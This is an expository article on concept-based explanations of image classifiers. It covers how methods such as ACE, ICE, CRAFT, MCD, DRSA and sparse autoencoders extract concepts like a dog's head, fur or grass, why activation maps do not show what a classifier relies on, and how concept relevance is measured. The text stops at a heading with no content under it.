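# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: telling an animal's face, body and background apart

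## What it means to say that a classifier relies on the face

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as golden retriever, zebra or airliner. Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs rather than writing rules for it. The usual collection in this research, the standard version of ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting classifier can be very accurate, but nobody can tell by reading the weights whether it recognises a golden retriever by its face, its coat, or the lawn it is so often photographed on. This matters because a classifier that relies on the lawn will probably do badly on a dog in the snow.

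Researchers try to find out what a classifier relies on by using post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's decision produced afterwards, without changing the model. Concept-based explanations are one family of these. They use recurring patterns inside the classifier, called concepts, and show each concept as a highlighted region on photographs. When the highlight covers a dog's face, most people conclude that the classifier relies on the face. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the classifier computes its answer and what the highlight measures.

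### From pixels to a score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from those of the layer before. The hidden layers, those between the input and the final answer, usually keep the arrangement of the picture but make it coarser. ResNet-50, a widely used network, ends with a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, each holding a list of 2,048 numbers. Such a list is called a feature vector. Its entries, alone or in combination, vary with the presence of simple edges in early layers and of things like fur or wheels in later ones.

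The last step is simple enough to write out. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, describe it for networks that end, as ResNet-50 does, by averaging. The network averages the feature vectors over all locations, which gives one vector $\phi$ with $F$ entries. For each class it also has a list of weights $w$ of the same length and a constant $b$, and it computes

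$$\text{logit} = \phi \cdot w + b = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots + \phi_F w_F + b.$$

The logit is the class's score before a final formula turns all the scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Increasing an entry raises the class's logit if the entry's weight is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the weight is zero.

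Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 compute their feature vectors with filters. A filter is a small template of weights that the network slides across the image, recording at every position how well the template matches. Lecturers at MIT summarize the idea as looking locally and sharing the same parameters everywhere. Each filter produces a grid of match scores called a feature map, and the feature vector at a location consists of the values of all the feature maps there. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so each step widens the part of the image that can influence a single vector. In *Applied Deep Learning*, Bereyhi (2024) presents this growth with depth as the general pattern of such networks.

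The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the photograph into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in the base model) and adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The vectors then pass through twelve or more layers built around self-attention, which gives each vector a weighted mixture of information from all the others. A classification layer computes the logits from the class token alone, though some later transformers average the patch vectors instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that self-attention is global, whereas every layer of a convolutional network is local by design. Information from one corner of the photograph can therefore reach the opposite corner in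 the first layer of a vision transformer.

### What a heatmap leaves open

According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), heatmaps are the most common way to show what matters in an image. A heatmap is a layer of colour over the photograph whose intensity shows each pixel's estimated contribution to the output. One method of estimating this contribution computes the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* objects that such a map carries only local and linear information. It approximates the classifier near one image and is a poor basis for claims about how the classifier treats images in general.

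Even if the estimate is right, the heatmap shows only which place mattered, not which property of that place. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap is strongest on the bird's head, especially on a black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or its shape matters, or how the head compares with the spotted plumage. In another of their examples, a network estimates people's ages. The heatmaps for three faces that it puts into different age groups all mark the region around the eyes, so they don't show how the network distinguishes a young child from a pensioner.

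A bright patch on a dog's head is just as ambiguous. The classifier may be responding to the particular arrangement of eyes, nose and ears, which most people would call recognising a face, or it could equally be responding to golden colour or short fur that happens to be on the head. It may respond to several of these at once, and a heatmap adds their contributions into one number per pixel. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) call such explanations entangled.

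### A golden retriever on grass

Concept-based methods are meant to supply the missing "what". Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever standing on grass. (The breed is a regular test case in this literature; Vielhaben and colleagues, for example, included it among the ten ImageNet classes in their experiments.) A researcher runs many photographs of golden retrievers through the classifier, collects the feature vectors from one hidden layer, and uses an extraction algorithm to look for patterns that recur among them. Say it returns three. For each pattern, the researcher measures how strongly it is present in the feature vector at each location in the retriever photograph's grid, then enlarges the resulting coarse grid to the size of the photograph. The enlarged grid is called a concept activation map. One of the three maps is bright over the dog's head, another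 over its back and flanks, and the third over the grass.

The algorithm doesn't name the patterns it finds. To learn what a pattern stands for, the researcher looks at its example images, the photographs or crops that activate it most. If they all show dogs' heads, the researcher names the concept "head", and names the other two "fur" and "grass" in the same way. Once a concept is called "head", it is easy to go on to say that the classifier relies on the dog's face.

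That step needs four premises:

1. The concept carries weight in the decision.
2. It stands for the face alone and not for the whole animal.
3. What the classifier reads at the face comes from the face's pixels.
4. Viewers recognise the part that the map shows.

A concept activation map measures where a concept is present, not how much it affects the decision. The head concept is a direction $c$, a fixed list of 2,048 numbers that the network adds, in larger or smaller amounts, to the feature vectors wherever there is a head. By the formula above, its effect on the golden retriever logit is proportional to $c \cdot w$. If that product is zero, the map can be bright over every head in the collection without the concept changing the logit, although the concept could still help by lowering the logit of a rival breed. Many extraction algorithms pick out patterns by some statistic of the feature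 vectors, without regard to the output, and Chormai and colleagues warn that such methods may extract directions to which the model is mostly invariant. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also lists as a major concern that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model classifies by. This is why researchers are also interested in concept relevance, the amount a concept contributes to the logit of a class, according to the explanation.

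Even when the relevance is high, "head" may be too narrow a name. A network that learns to tell golden retrievers from other classes gains nothing obvious from keeping the head and the body apart when both are evidence for the same class. One pattern might cover the entire dog and merely be strongest at the head. With a brightness cut-off, its map would cover only the head, and the strongest example images would all show heads, even though the decision relied on the whole dog. Vielhaben and colleagues also observe that nothing in training forces a network to store different parts of an animal in directions at right angles to each other. The directions for head and fur can overlap, and what each map shows then depends partly on how the algorithm divides the portion they share.

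The premise about pixels is locality, meaning that the features at a part's location come mainly from that part's pixels. A concept activation map shows where feature vectors sit in the grid, so it can be read as a map of the photograph only if locality holds. Vielhaben and colleagues name locality as the prerequisite for drawing concept maps on the input image. It is worth checking in convolutional networks, because the region behind each vector grows with depth, and in transformers, because self-attention can move information anywhere. The vector at the retriever's nose may carry some information about the chest below it or the grass around it. With enough of this leakage, a "face" map could stay bright because of pixels nowhere near the face.

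Finally, people supply the word "face". Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) worry about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing assumptions, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Someone who expects a dog classifier to look for faces will readily find a face in a blurry highlight. If one viewer thinks the example images show muzzles and another thinks they show dogs seen from the front, then "relies on the face" has no agreed meaning, even if the calculations behind the map are sound.

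These premises can fail separately. An explanation might credit the head concept with 40 per cent of the logit, and the sum might be correct, even though much of the credited signal came from the body. When a premise fails, the classifier may well still rely on the face, but the "head" map is no longer evidence that it does.

A more direct way to test the conclusion is to remove the part. A researcher hides or replaces the retriever's face, leaves every other pixel alone, runs the classifier again and compares the logits. A part intervention like this needs no concepts and no one to interpret a map, so it does not depend on the four premises. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of language models, states the general reasoning: if a model relies on some piece of encoded information, removing it should harm performance on a task that requires it. The test has its own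 difficulties, including the choice of what to put in place of the face. A drop in the logit also shows only that the face region matters, which again leaves open what the classifier takes from it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish between causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) and causal role (what the component does).

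### Representing, using and needing a face

"Relies on the face" is a loose phrase, and people use it for at least three claims of different strength.

The weakest is that the classifier represents faces. This means that its feature vectors contain information about them. The usual check is a probe, a small additional classifier that a researcher trains on the feature vectors to answer a question such as "is the dog's face visible?" A probe that succeeds proves that the information is there, and it leaves open whether the original classifier does anything with it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the gap as a proposition: a readout can recover a property from a network's representation even though changing that property makes no difference to the classifier's answer. For the retriever, let $V$ be 1 when the face is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let $y$ be the answer.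 The classifier represents the face without using it if a probe can read $V$ from the feature vectors and yet

$$P(y \mid do(V = 1)) = P(y \mid do(V = 0)).$$

Here "do" means setting $V$ by intervention instead of waiting for it to vary. A simple example would be a head direction whose product with $w$ is zero for every class.

The gap also appears outside constructed cases. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts simple shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the shapes' locations, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at those locations, but the same replacement changed the answer. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

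A classifier uses the face if changing only the face changes the output. It needs the face if it gives the wrong class without it. Suppose the golden retriever logit is 12 for the full photograph, and the logit for the nearest rival, Labrador retriever, is always 7. Hiding the face lowers the golden retriever logit to 9, and hiding the body instead lowers it to 8. Both are still above 7, so the classifier uses both parts but doesn't need either one as long as the other is visible. If hiding both lowers the logit to 3, the answer changes to Labrador retriever, so the classifier needs at least one of them.

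Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define sufficiency and necessity exactly for sets of pixels. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives its original label when everything else is masked. It is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. Both definitions require a minimal set, one from which no pixel could be dropped. The retriever's face could easily be sufficient without being necessary, because the body might be sufficient as well. Such redundancy is common. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) both describe images with several separate minimal regions, each enough to preserve at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence.

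Adding pixels to a sufficient set can also change the classifier's answer. Kelly and Chockler show a small set of pixels that is enough for "ladybug" on its own, and a slightly larger set from the same photograph that the classifier labels as a young newt. Similarly, a classifier that recognizes an animal from its face against a blank background may give a different answer once part of the body or the lawn is visible.

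Redundancy makes negative results hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier uses whichever is stronger, the evidence from the face or the evidence from the body. Hiding the face in a full-length photograph with a clearly visible body may change nothing, but the same classifier depends entirely on the face in a close-up. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem inside the network, where later components can partly compensate when researchers switch off an earlier one. If hiding only the face doesn't change the output, then the classifier doesn't need the face in that photograph, but this is much weaker evidence about whether it ever uses the face.

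Neuroscientists have already worked through this problem in studying how the brain perceives faces. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers first took cells that respond selectively to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects. Experiments with lesions, drugs and electrical stimulation later established that these cells contribute to perceiving faces. Researchers still didn't know what the cells compute, and they needed explicit models and new experiments to address that question.

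## How concepts are extracted from a trained classifier

Researchers use several algorithms to extract patterns like the three in the golden retriever example. Depending on the algorithm, a concept can be a cluster of similar image pieces, a single direction in the space of feature vectors, a subspace (all the combinations of several directions), or one item from a large learned dictionary. The choice of algorithm affects whether the dog's head is extracted as a concept and, if so, where its edge lies.

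| Form of a concept | Methods and years | What the algorithm sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of image pieces | ACE (2019) | Pieces cut out of photographs |
| Direction | ICE (2021), CRAFT (2022) | Grid locations (ICE), square crops (CRAFT) |
| Subspace | DRSA (2022), MCD (2023), HU-MCD (2025) | Grid locations (DRSA, MCD), cut-out pieces (HU-MCD) |
| Dictionary item | Sparse autoencoders (on image models by 2024) | Grid locations or whole images |

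Most of these methods do the same kind of arithmetic. Stack $n$ feature vectors, each with $d$ numbers, as the rows of a table $A$. The algorithm looks for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx ZD.$$

Each row of $D$ is a pattern of $d$ numbers, and the matching column of $Z$ lists how much of that pattern each feature vector contains. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the extraction methods of its time in this form, known as dictionary learning. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) adds that the methods differ only in their constraints. For example, one method might forbid negative entries, and another might allow only a few nonzero entries in each row of $Z$.

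### Clusters of image pieces

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, is the oldest method in the table. Before it, researchers could only test concepts for which somebody had collected labelled examples. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) start from unlabelled pieces of photographs of a single class, using 50 photographs per class in their ImageNet experiments. SLIC, a segmentation program, divides each photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that some pieces can hold a whole object and others only a texture. This gives 145 pieces per photograph and 7,250 per class.

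The classifier accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE enlarges each piece and fills the area around it with grey. It then runs the result through the classifier (here Inception-V3, a convolutional network) and records the numbers that one late layer computes. This layer is a compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones, which are better at matching objects.

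K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the pieces into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres among the feature vectors, then repeatedly assigns every piece to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its pieces. ACE keeps the 40 pieces nearest to each centre and drops clusters that have few members or come from few photographs. This step should keep asphalt, which is in almost every photograph of a police van, and remove a patch of grass from one photograph. A separate score then ranks the remaining clusters by importance.

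ACE displays a concept by showing some of its pieces beside the photographs they came from. To mark the concept on a new photograph, one cuts it up in the same way and assigns each piece to the concept whose examples it most resembles. All the outlines therefore come from SLIC, which groups nearby pixels of similar colour. On a golden retriever, it may well produce a piece that runs from the cheek down to the shoulder, because the coat's colour hardly changes there. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that superpixels are sometimes meaningless or contain several things at once. They chose superpixels because the better segmentation programs of the time were slow and mostly couldn't work at several resolutions.

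*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) objects that ACE explains image regions rather than internal concepts, because the segmentation doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. This is a fair criticism of where the segments' edges fall, but it goes a little far as a criticism of the whole method. The classifier's features determine which segments are clustered together, so a cluster of heads is some evidence that the classifier computes similar features for different heads. Enlarging the segments is a more serious problem because, as Vielhaben and colleagues point out, it produces artificial images, sometimes with distorted proportions, and discards scale, so an ear can fill as much of the input as an entire dog.

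The clusters can also be finer than people would expect. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or they should count as one concept.

### Borrowed outlines from a segmentation model

In their method, HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues replaced both the superpixels and the grey filling. They outline segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large neural network from 2023 that marks out objects and their parts. They run SAM on 400 photographs per class and take the finest division it offers, ignoring any mask (the set of pixels inside an outline) that covers less than 1 per cent of the picture. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, that limit is about 500 pixels, so the eye of a dog in the middle distance is too small to become a segment.

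HU-MCD passes the mask through the classifier along with the photograph, instead of filling the surroundings with grey. After each layer, it discards the values that depend only on hidden pixels, so the network behaves roughly as if its input had the shape of the dog's head.

The original version of the technique pads the visible region with averages of neighbouring pixels, but SAM's masks fit so closely that this padding could erase the shape of an object such as a car tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore give the first layer the whole photograph and start masking after that layer. Its filters are 7 pixels wide in ResNet-50, so each segment keeps a narrow rim of its surroundings. If a mask covers more than a quarter of the photograph, they shrink it by the width of a filter, because a mask of a lawn could otherwise reveal the outline of a dog standing on it.

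The method next clusters the segments by their features and turns each cluster into a subspace, using the procedure that MCD introduced (see below). It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per photograph, so SAM also influences the number of concepts. On the concept activation map, each segment gets a single value for how strongly the concept is present in it, so it appears as a uniform patch whose border comes from SAM.

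SAM learned from human-annotated masks. Grobrügge and colleagues credit this training for how easily viewers can tell HU-MCD's concepts apart. But the same training weakens the inference from "the map covers the face" to "the classifier relies on the face", because SAM can separate parts that the classifier does not distinguish.

Even if a classifier responds to golden fur anywhere on a dog, SAM may outline the head and the torso separately, because the algorithm uses the classifier's features only afterwards, to sort the segments into clusters. Head and torso segments could end up in different clusters for a minor reason, such as the dark nose or the rounder outline of the head, and the map would then show a perfectly cut-out head. The two clusters would be evidence that the classifier's features differ somehow between heads and torsos, but the clean edge at the neck would reflect only SAM's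 segmentation.

HU-MCD clusters the features of a head shown without its body, which generally differ from the vectors that the classifier computes at the head when the whole dog is visible. Isolating the head removes much of the leakage from the clustering step, but the classifier's decision on the full photograph may still depend on that leakage.

### Directions

ICE, or Invertible Concept-based Explanations, does without a segmenter. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, run whole photographs through the classifier and collect the feature vectors from its last grid. With ResNet-50's grid of 7 by 7 locations, a hundred photographs give 4,900 vectors. These become the rows of a table $V$, which the method splits into

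$$V = SP + U.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept, represented as a direction with 2,048 entries. $S$ holds a score for every concept at every location, and $U$ is what the concepts don't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues favour non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which makes $U$ as small as possible without using negative numbers in $S$ or $P$. NMF therefore builds each feature vector only by adding concepts together. The feature values in the networks they study are never negative either.

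ICE can also use k-means or principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with two concepts, mouth and eyes. As a made-up numerical version of their example, suppose the feature vectors are $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$, where the first entry stands for "mouth" and the second for "eyes".

NMF with two concepts recovers mouth and eyes, and represents the third vector as two units of each. K-means with three clusters puts each vector in its own cluster, so "mouth and eyes" becomes a third concept. PCA subtracts the average, $(2, 2)$, from each vector and returns the direction $(1, -1)$, or "more mouth and less eyes". With the average and this direction, one number per vector is enough to reproduce all three exactly, but few people would recognise the direction as a part of a face.

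Because the factorisation is invertible, one can feed $SP$ back into the rest of the classifier and check how much the output changes. PCA was the most accurate of the three methods by this test on ImageNet, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. Zhang and colleagues still prefer NMF because people find its concepts easier to interpret than PCA's.

The user chooses the number of concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 per class. With PCA, adding a concept leaves the earlier ones unchanged. NMF computes a new set of directions each time, so the "head" concept may differ between a ten-concept explanation and an eleven-concept one.

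ICE draws a map by arranging a concept's scores in a grid over the photograph, rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, and highlighting the regions above 0.5. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide on a photograph of the usual size, so a retriever's whole head may occupy only a few cells. The edge of the highlight depends on this grid and on the cut-off, so the neck counts as part of the "head" if it scores 0.55 but not if it scores 0.45. Rescaling each photograph's scores separately can also mislead, because it makes the strongest location bright even when the concept is barely present.

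CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) applies NMF to the features of image crops. Fel and colleagues first collect the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, because they want to explain the model rather than the labels. They cut these images into crops, enlarge each crop to the input size, and average its features over the grid to get one vector per crop. Training for many modern classifiers includes enlarged crops, so these inputs resemble the training data more than ACE's fragments in grey frames do. But crop size affects which concepts can be extracted. If nearly every crop with a retriever's muzzle also includes its chest, the factorisation is unlikely to separate the two.

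Fel and colleagues criticize ICE because it would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism seems doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues put the vectors from all locations into one table without recording where each came from. Two patches of grass would get different concepts only if the classifier's features for them differed.

CRAFT's main addition is recursion. A classifier has to separate its classes by the last layer, and in doing so it tends to merge the feature vectors of images from the same class. A concept from a late layer can therefore blend several things. If a concept is hard to understand, the user takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain it most strongly, computes their features at an earlier layer, and runs NMF again to get sub-concepts.

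For the English springer, a spaniel, Fel and colleagues show concepts that they read as eyes, nose and fluffy ears. When such a fine division comes from an earlier layer, it shows that the classifier separated these parts at that stage, but later layers may have merged them before the decision. A person also decides when to stop dividing the concepts.

Unlike concept activation maps, CRAFT's maps show which regions of an image a concept's score is sensitive to. For a new photograph, the method holds the concept directions fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best reproduce the photograph's features. It then uses gradients to trace a concept's score back to the image. Because the scores come from an optimisation procedure rather than a formula, Fel and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which calculates how the solution of an optimisation problem shifts when its inputs change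 slightly. They rank the concepts by another measure, called Sobol indices. They also note that NMF has no guarantee of a unique solution, although their results varied little from run to run.

### Subspaces and the remainder

A concept represented by a single direction can vary only in strength. A dog's head seen from the front and the same head in profile may produce different feature vectors, so with one direction per concept they might count as two concepts. In MCD (Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery), a concept can contain several directions and all their mixtures. Vielhaben and colleagues present this as the last in a series of increasingly loose definitions. The first equates a concept with one entry of the feature vector, the second allows any directions that are at right angles to each other, and the third drops that requirement.

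To find the subspaces, MCD uses sparse subspace clustering. The idea is that a vector in a subspace can be written as a mixture of other vectors from the same subspace. For every feature vector $\phi_i$ the algorithm looks for coefficients such that

$$\phi_i \approx \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}\,\phi_j,$$

with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. A vector from a retriever's muzzle will mostly draw on other muzzle vectors, because grass vectors are of little use in composing it. The algorithm treats $|r_{ij}| + |r_{ji}|$ as the strength of a link between two vectors. After removing outliers, it divides the resulting network into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. K-means, by contrast, sorts vectors by distance and may separate a faint instance of a pattern from a strong one, even though both point in the same direction.

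PCA then finds the main directions within each group, and a rule for estimating dimension determines how many to keep. For a ResNet-50 with an improved training procedure, Vielhaben and colleagues kept 44 directions per concept on average. The user can set the number of concepts or take it from the largest gap in a set of numbers that describe the network of links. In their main comparisons, Vielhaben and colleagues used enough concepts to cover half of a class's weight vector, as measured by a completeness score. This took 4.8 concepts per class on average, against 147 for the PCA version of ICE, whose concepts have one direction each.

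Five concepts of this size take up only some 200 of the 2,048 dimensions. Everything at right angles to all of them goes into the orthogonal complement, which MCD treats as one extra concept without a name. ACE has no such remainder and discards whatever doesn't fit. With the complement included, every feature vector has exactly one decomposition,

$$\phi = \phi^1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{n_c} + \phi^{\perp},$$

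where $\phi^l$ is the portion in concept $l$ and $\phi^{\perp}$ the portion in the complement. The complement isn't necessarily empty of recognisable content. In a photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found that it mainly covered the background.

The value of the concept activation map at a location is the length of $\phi^l$ there, divided by the length of the longest feature vector in the photograph. MCD enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating smoothly between neighbouring cells. Grobrügge and colleagues criticise the results as ambiguous and block-like because the cells don't follow the edges of objects. They are right, but the blocks come from the classifier's own grid. The smooth contours from interpolation add no detail about what the classifier computed.

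When concepts overlap, the exact decomposition makes the measured strength of one concept depend on the directions found for the others. Suppose, again in two dimensions, that the head direction is $(1, 0)$, the fur direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the feature vector at the retriever's cheek is $(1.8, 0.6)$. The vector is then one unit of head plus one unit of fur. If the clustering had come out slightly differently and returned $(0, 1)$ as the fur direction, the same vector would be 1.8 units of head plus 0.6 units of fur. The head map at the cheek would be almost twice as strong, even though the classifier, the photograph and the head direction are unchanged.

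### Subspaces chosen by their effect on the output

All the methods so far look for patterns in the features and ask afterwards whether the patterns matter to the decision. DRSA (disentangled relevant subspace analysis) uses the output to choose the patterns. Chormai and colleagues divide the space of feature vectors into $K$ subspaces that are all at right angles to each other and together fill it. Adding up the portions then reproduces every feature vector perfectly, whichever subspaces one picks, so accuracy of reconstruction can't help in choosing between them. DRSA selects them by relevance. For a feature vector $a$, the relevance of subspace $k$ is

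$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the directions of the subspace, and $c$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the features. $R_k$ is large if the features and the response both have a large component in the subspace and the two components point the same way. The algorithm discards negative values and looks for the subspaces that maximise

$$\mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\;\mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\;R^{+}_{k,n},$$

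where $n$ runs over the feature vectors in the sample. $\mathbb{M}^{p}$ is a kind of average: raise the numbers to the power $p$, take their mean, and undo the power.

The two powers have opposite effects. With $p = 2$, relevances of 6 and 0 on two feature vectors average to 4.2, while 3 and 3 average to 3, so the objective is higher for a subspace that is very relevant in some places than for one that is mildly relevant everywhere. With $p = 0.5$, two subspaces that score 8 and 0 average to 2, while 4 and 4 average to 4, so the objective is higher when every subspace has a fair share of the relevance. The algorithm starts from random subspaces and alternates between improving the objective and restoring the right angles.

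Chormai and colleagues trained DRSA on 500 photographs per class, using 20 random locations from each photograph. Their main example is the class "basketball" in VGG16, an older convolutional network. They used four subspaces of equal size and interpreted the resulting maps as the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. Their heatmap method passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and each map keeps only the relevance that flows through one subspace. The maps therefore mark pixels that contribute to the output through a concept, and are sharper than a 7-by-7 grid would allow.

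The example is close to what we would want for an animal, because the method found four recognisable things without a segmenter. But Chormai and colleagues chose to have four subspaces of equal size, and the objective favours an even split. If a classifier relied almost entirely on the outfits, the method would still produce four subspaces, and the objective would push towards dividing the evidence from the outfits among them. The method also assumes that the subspaces are at right angles to each other. When Vielhaben and colleagues imposed this constraint on MCD, it became harder to separate a dog's head from its fur.

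### Items in a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the feature vectors of a larger one. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few items from a dictionary that usually has many more items than the vector has entries. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as

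$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, and $z$ has one entry per dictionary item. In the basic version $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary item, so an item is again a direction. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, made by adding up the items in the amounts given by $z$ and then adding the fixed offset $b$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

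$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the $K$ largest entries for each vector, BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit across a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each item. Matryoshka autoencoders learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

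The user sets the size of the dictionary, which *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts at twice to more than a hundred times the number of entries in the feature vector. In a typical case from *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of models that classify using concepts, a feature vector with 768 entries has a dictionary of 6,144 items. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 items trained on all of ImageNet. Each photograph supplied 261 vectors, and each vector could use only five items. Nobody can inspect so many items by hand, so researchers commonly collect the inputs that activate an item and have a language model propose a name for it.

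In a large dictionary, a concept can split into several items. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a bird's "striped belly", which may become one item for stripes and another for the belly, neither of which matches the phrase on its own. A general item can also fail to respond to cases that a more specialised item covers. For example, an item for dogs' heads might be inactive on retrievers because there is a separate item for retrievers' heads. Conversely, things that usually occur together can merge into one item. This is a particular concern for heads and bodies if the autoencoder works with a single vector for the whole image, since most photographs of dogs contain both.

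Klotz and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size by making pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. They matched groups of dictionary items to attributes that people had labelled, then checked whether the matched items switched on or off when the attribute changed. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change, and medium sizes gave the best compromise. A close statistical match between an item and the label "striped belly" is therefore weak evidence that the item responds to striped bellies.

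A map is easy to draw if the autoencoder works on the vectors of individual patches. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains one on a vision transformer with patches of 14 by 14 pixels and maps each item by its strength at each patch. The map's edges follow the patches, which are smaller than the grid cells that the edges follow in ICE and MCD.

### Which methods are current

The older methods ICE and CRAFT are still standard points of comparison. *FACE* (2025) adds to NMF a requirement that the reconstructed features lead to the classifier's original predictions, and compares the result with ICE, CRAFT and ACE. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) uses ICE as its worked example. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that ICE, CRAFT and FACE mostly highlight coarse regions of objects or isolated textures, but it bases this on visual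 examples and uses it to introduce a competing method.

Later work still uses ACE's procedure of cutting, encoding and clustering, but with better components. D-CBM, a 2025 method that *CBM-Bench* includes, gets its segments from SAM2, the successor to SAM, and groups them with k-means. HU-MCD also uses MCD's subspaces.

Much of the recent work is on sparse autoencoders. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares seven dictionary methods, using dictionaries 4 to 16 times the size of the feature vector, with between about 32 and 128 active items. Researchers mostly train such dictionaries on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, or on DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. Neither network has a fixed list of classes. A "dog's face" item from one of them shows what a general-purpose image model represents, but measuring how much that item contributes to a "golden retriever"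 decision requires a separate classification layer to connect it to the label.

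## How much a concept counts in the decision

Some concepts describe the feature vectors well but have little effect on the classifier's answer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* gives the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. Conversely, PCA may miss a dog's head that is equally present in every photograph, even if the classifier relies on it heavily, because PCA is designed to capture variation.

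MCD adds a relevance map to each concept's activation map, showing how much the concept's portion $\phi^l$ of the feature vector at each location adds to the class's logit. Vielhaben and colleagues compared the activation maps with the positive parts of the relevance maps on test photographs from ten classes and found a mean correlation of 0.45. They present this as a sanity check, since relevance should be high where a concept is strong. But this correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so the activation map is a poor guide to where the concept raises the logit.

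*FaCT* (2025), which studies a network whose logits are weighted sums of concept amounts, reports no distinguishable difference between activation maps and relevance maps. The two can look alike because, if a concept is a single direction, its relevance map is its activation map multiplied by a constant. The shape of the map for a one-direction "head" concept therefore doesn't show how much the head matters, and we need a separate number for that.

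### Measures of importance

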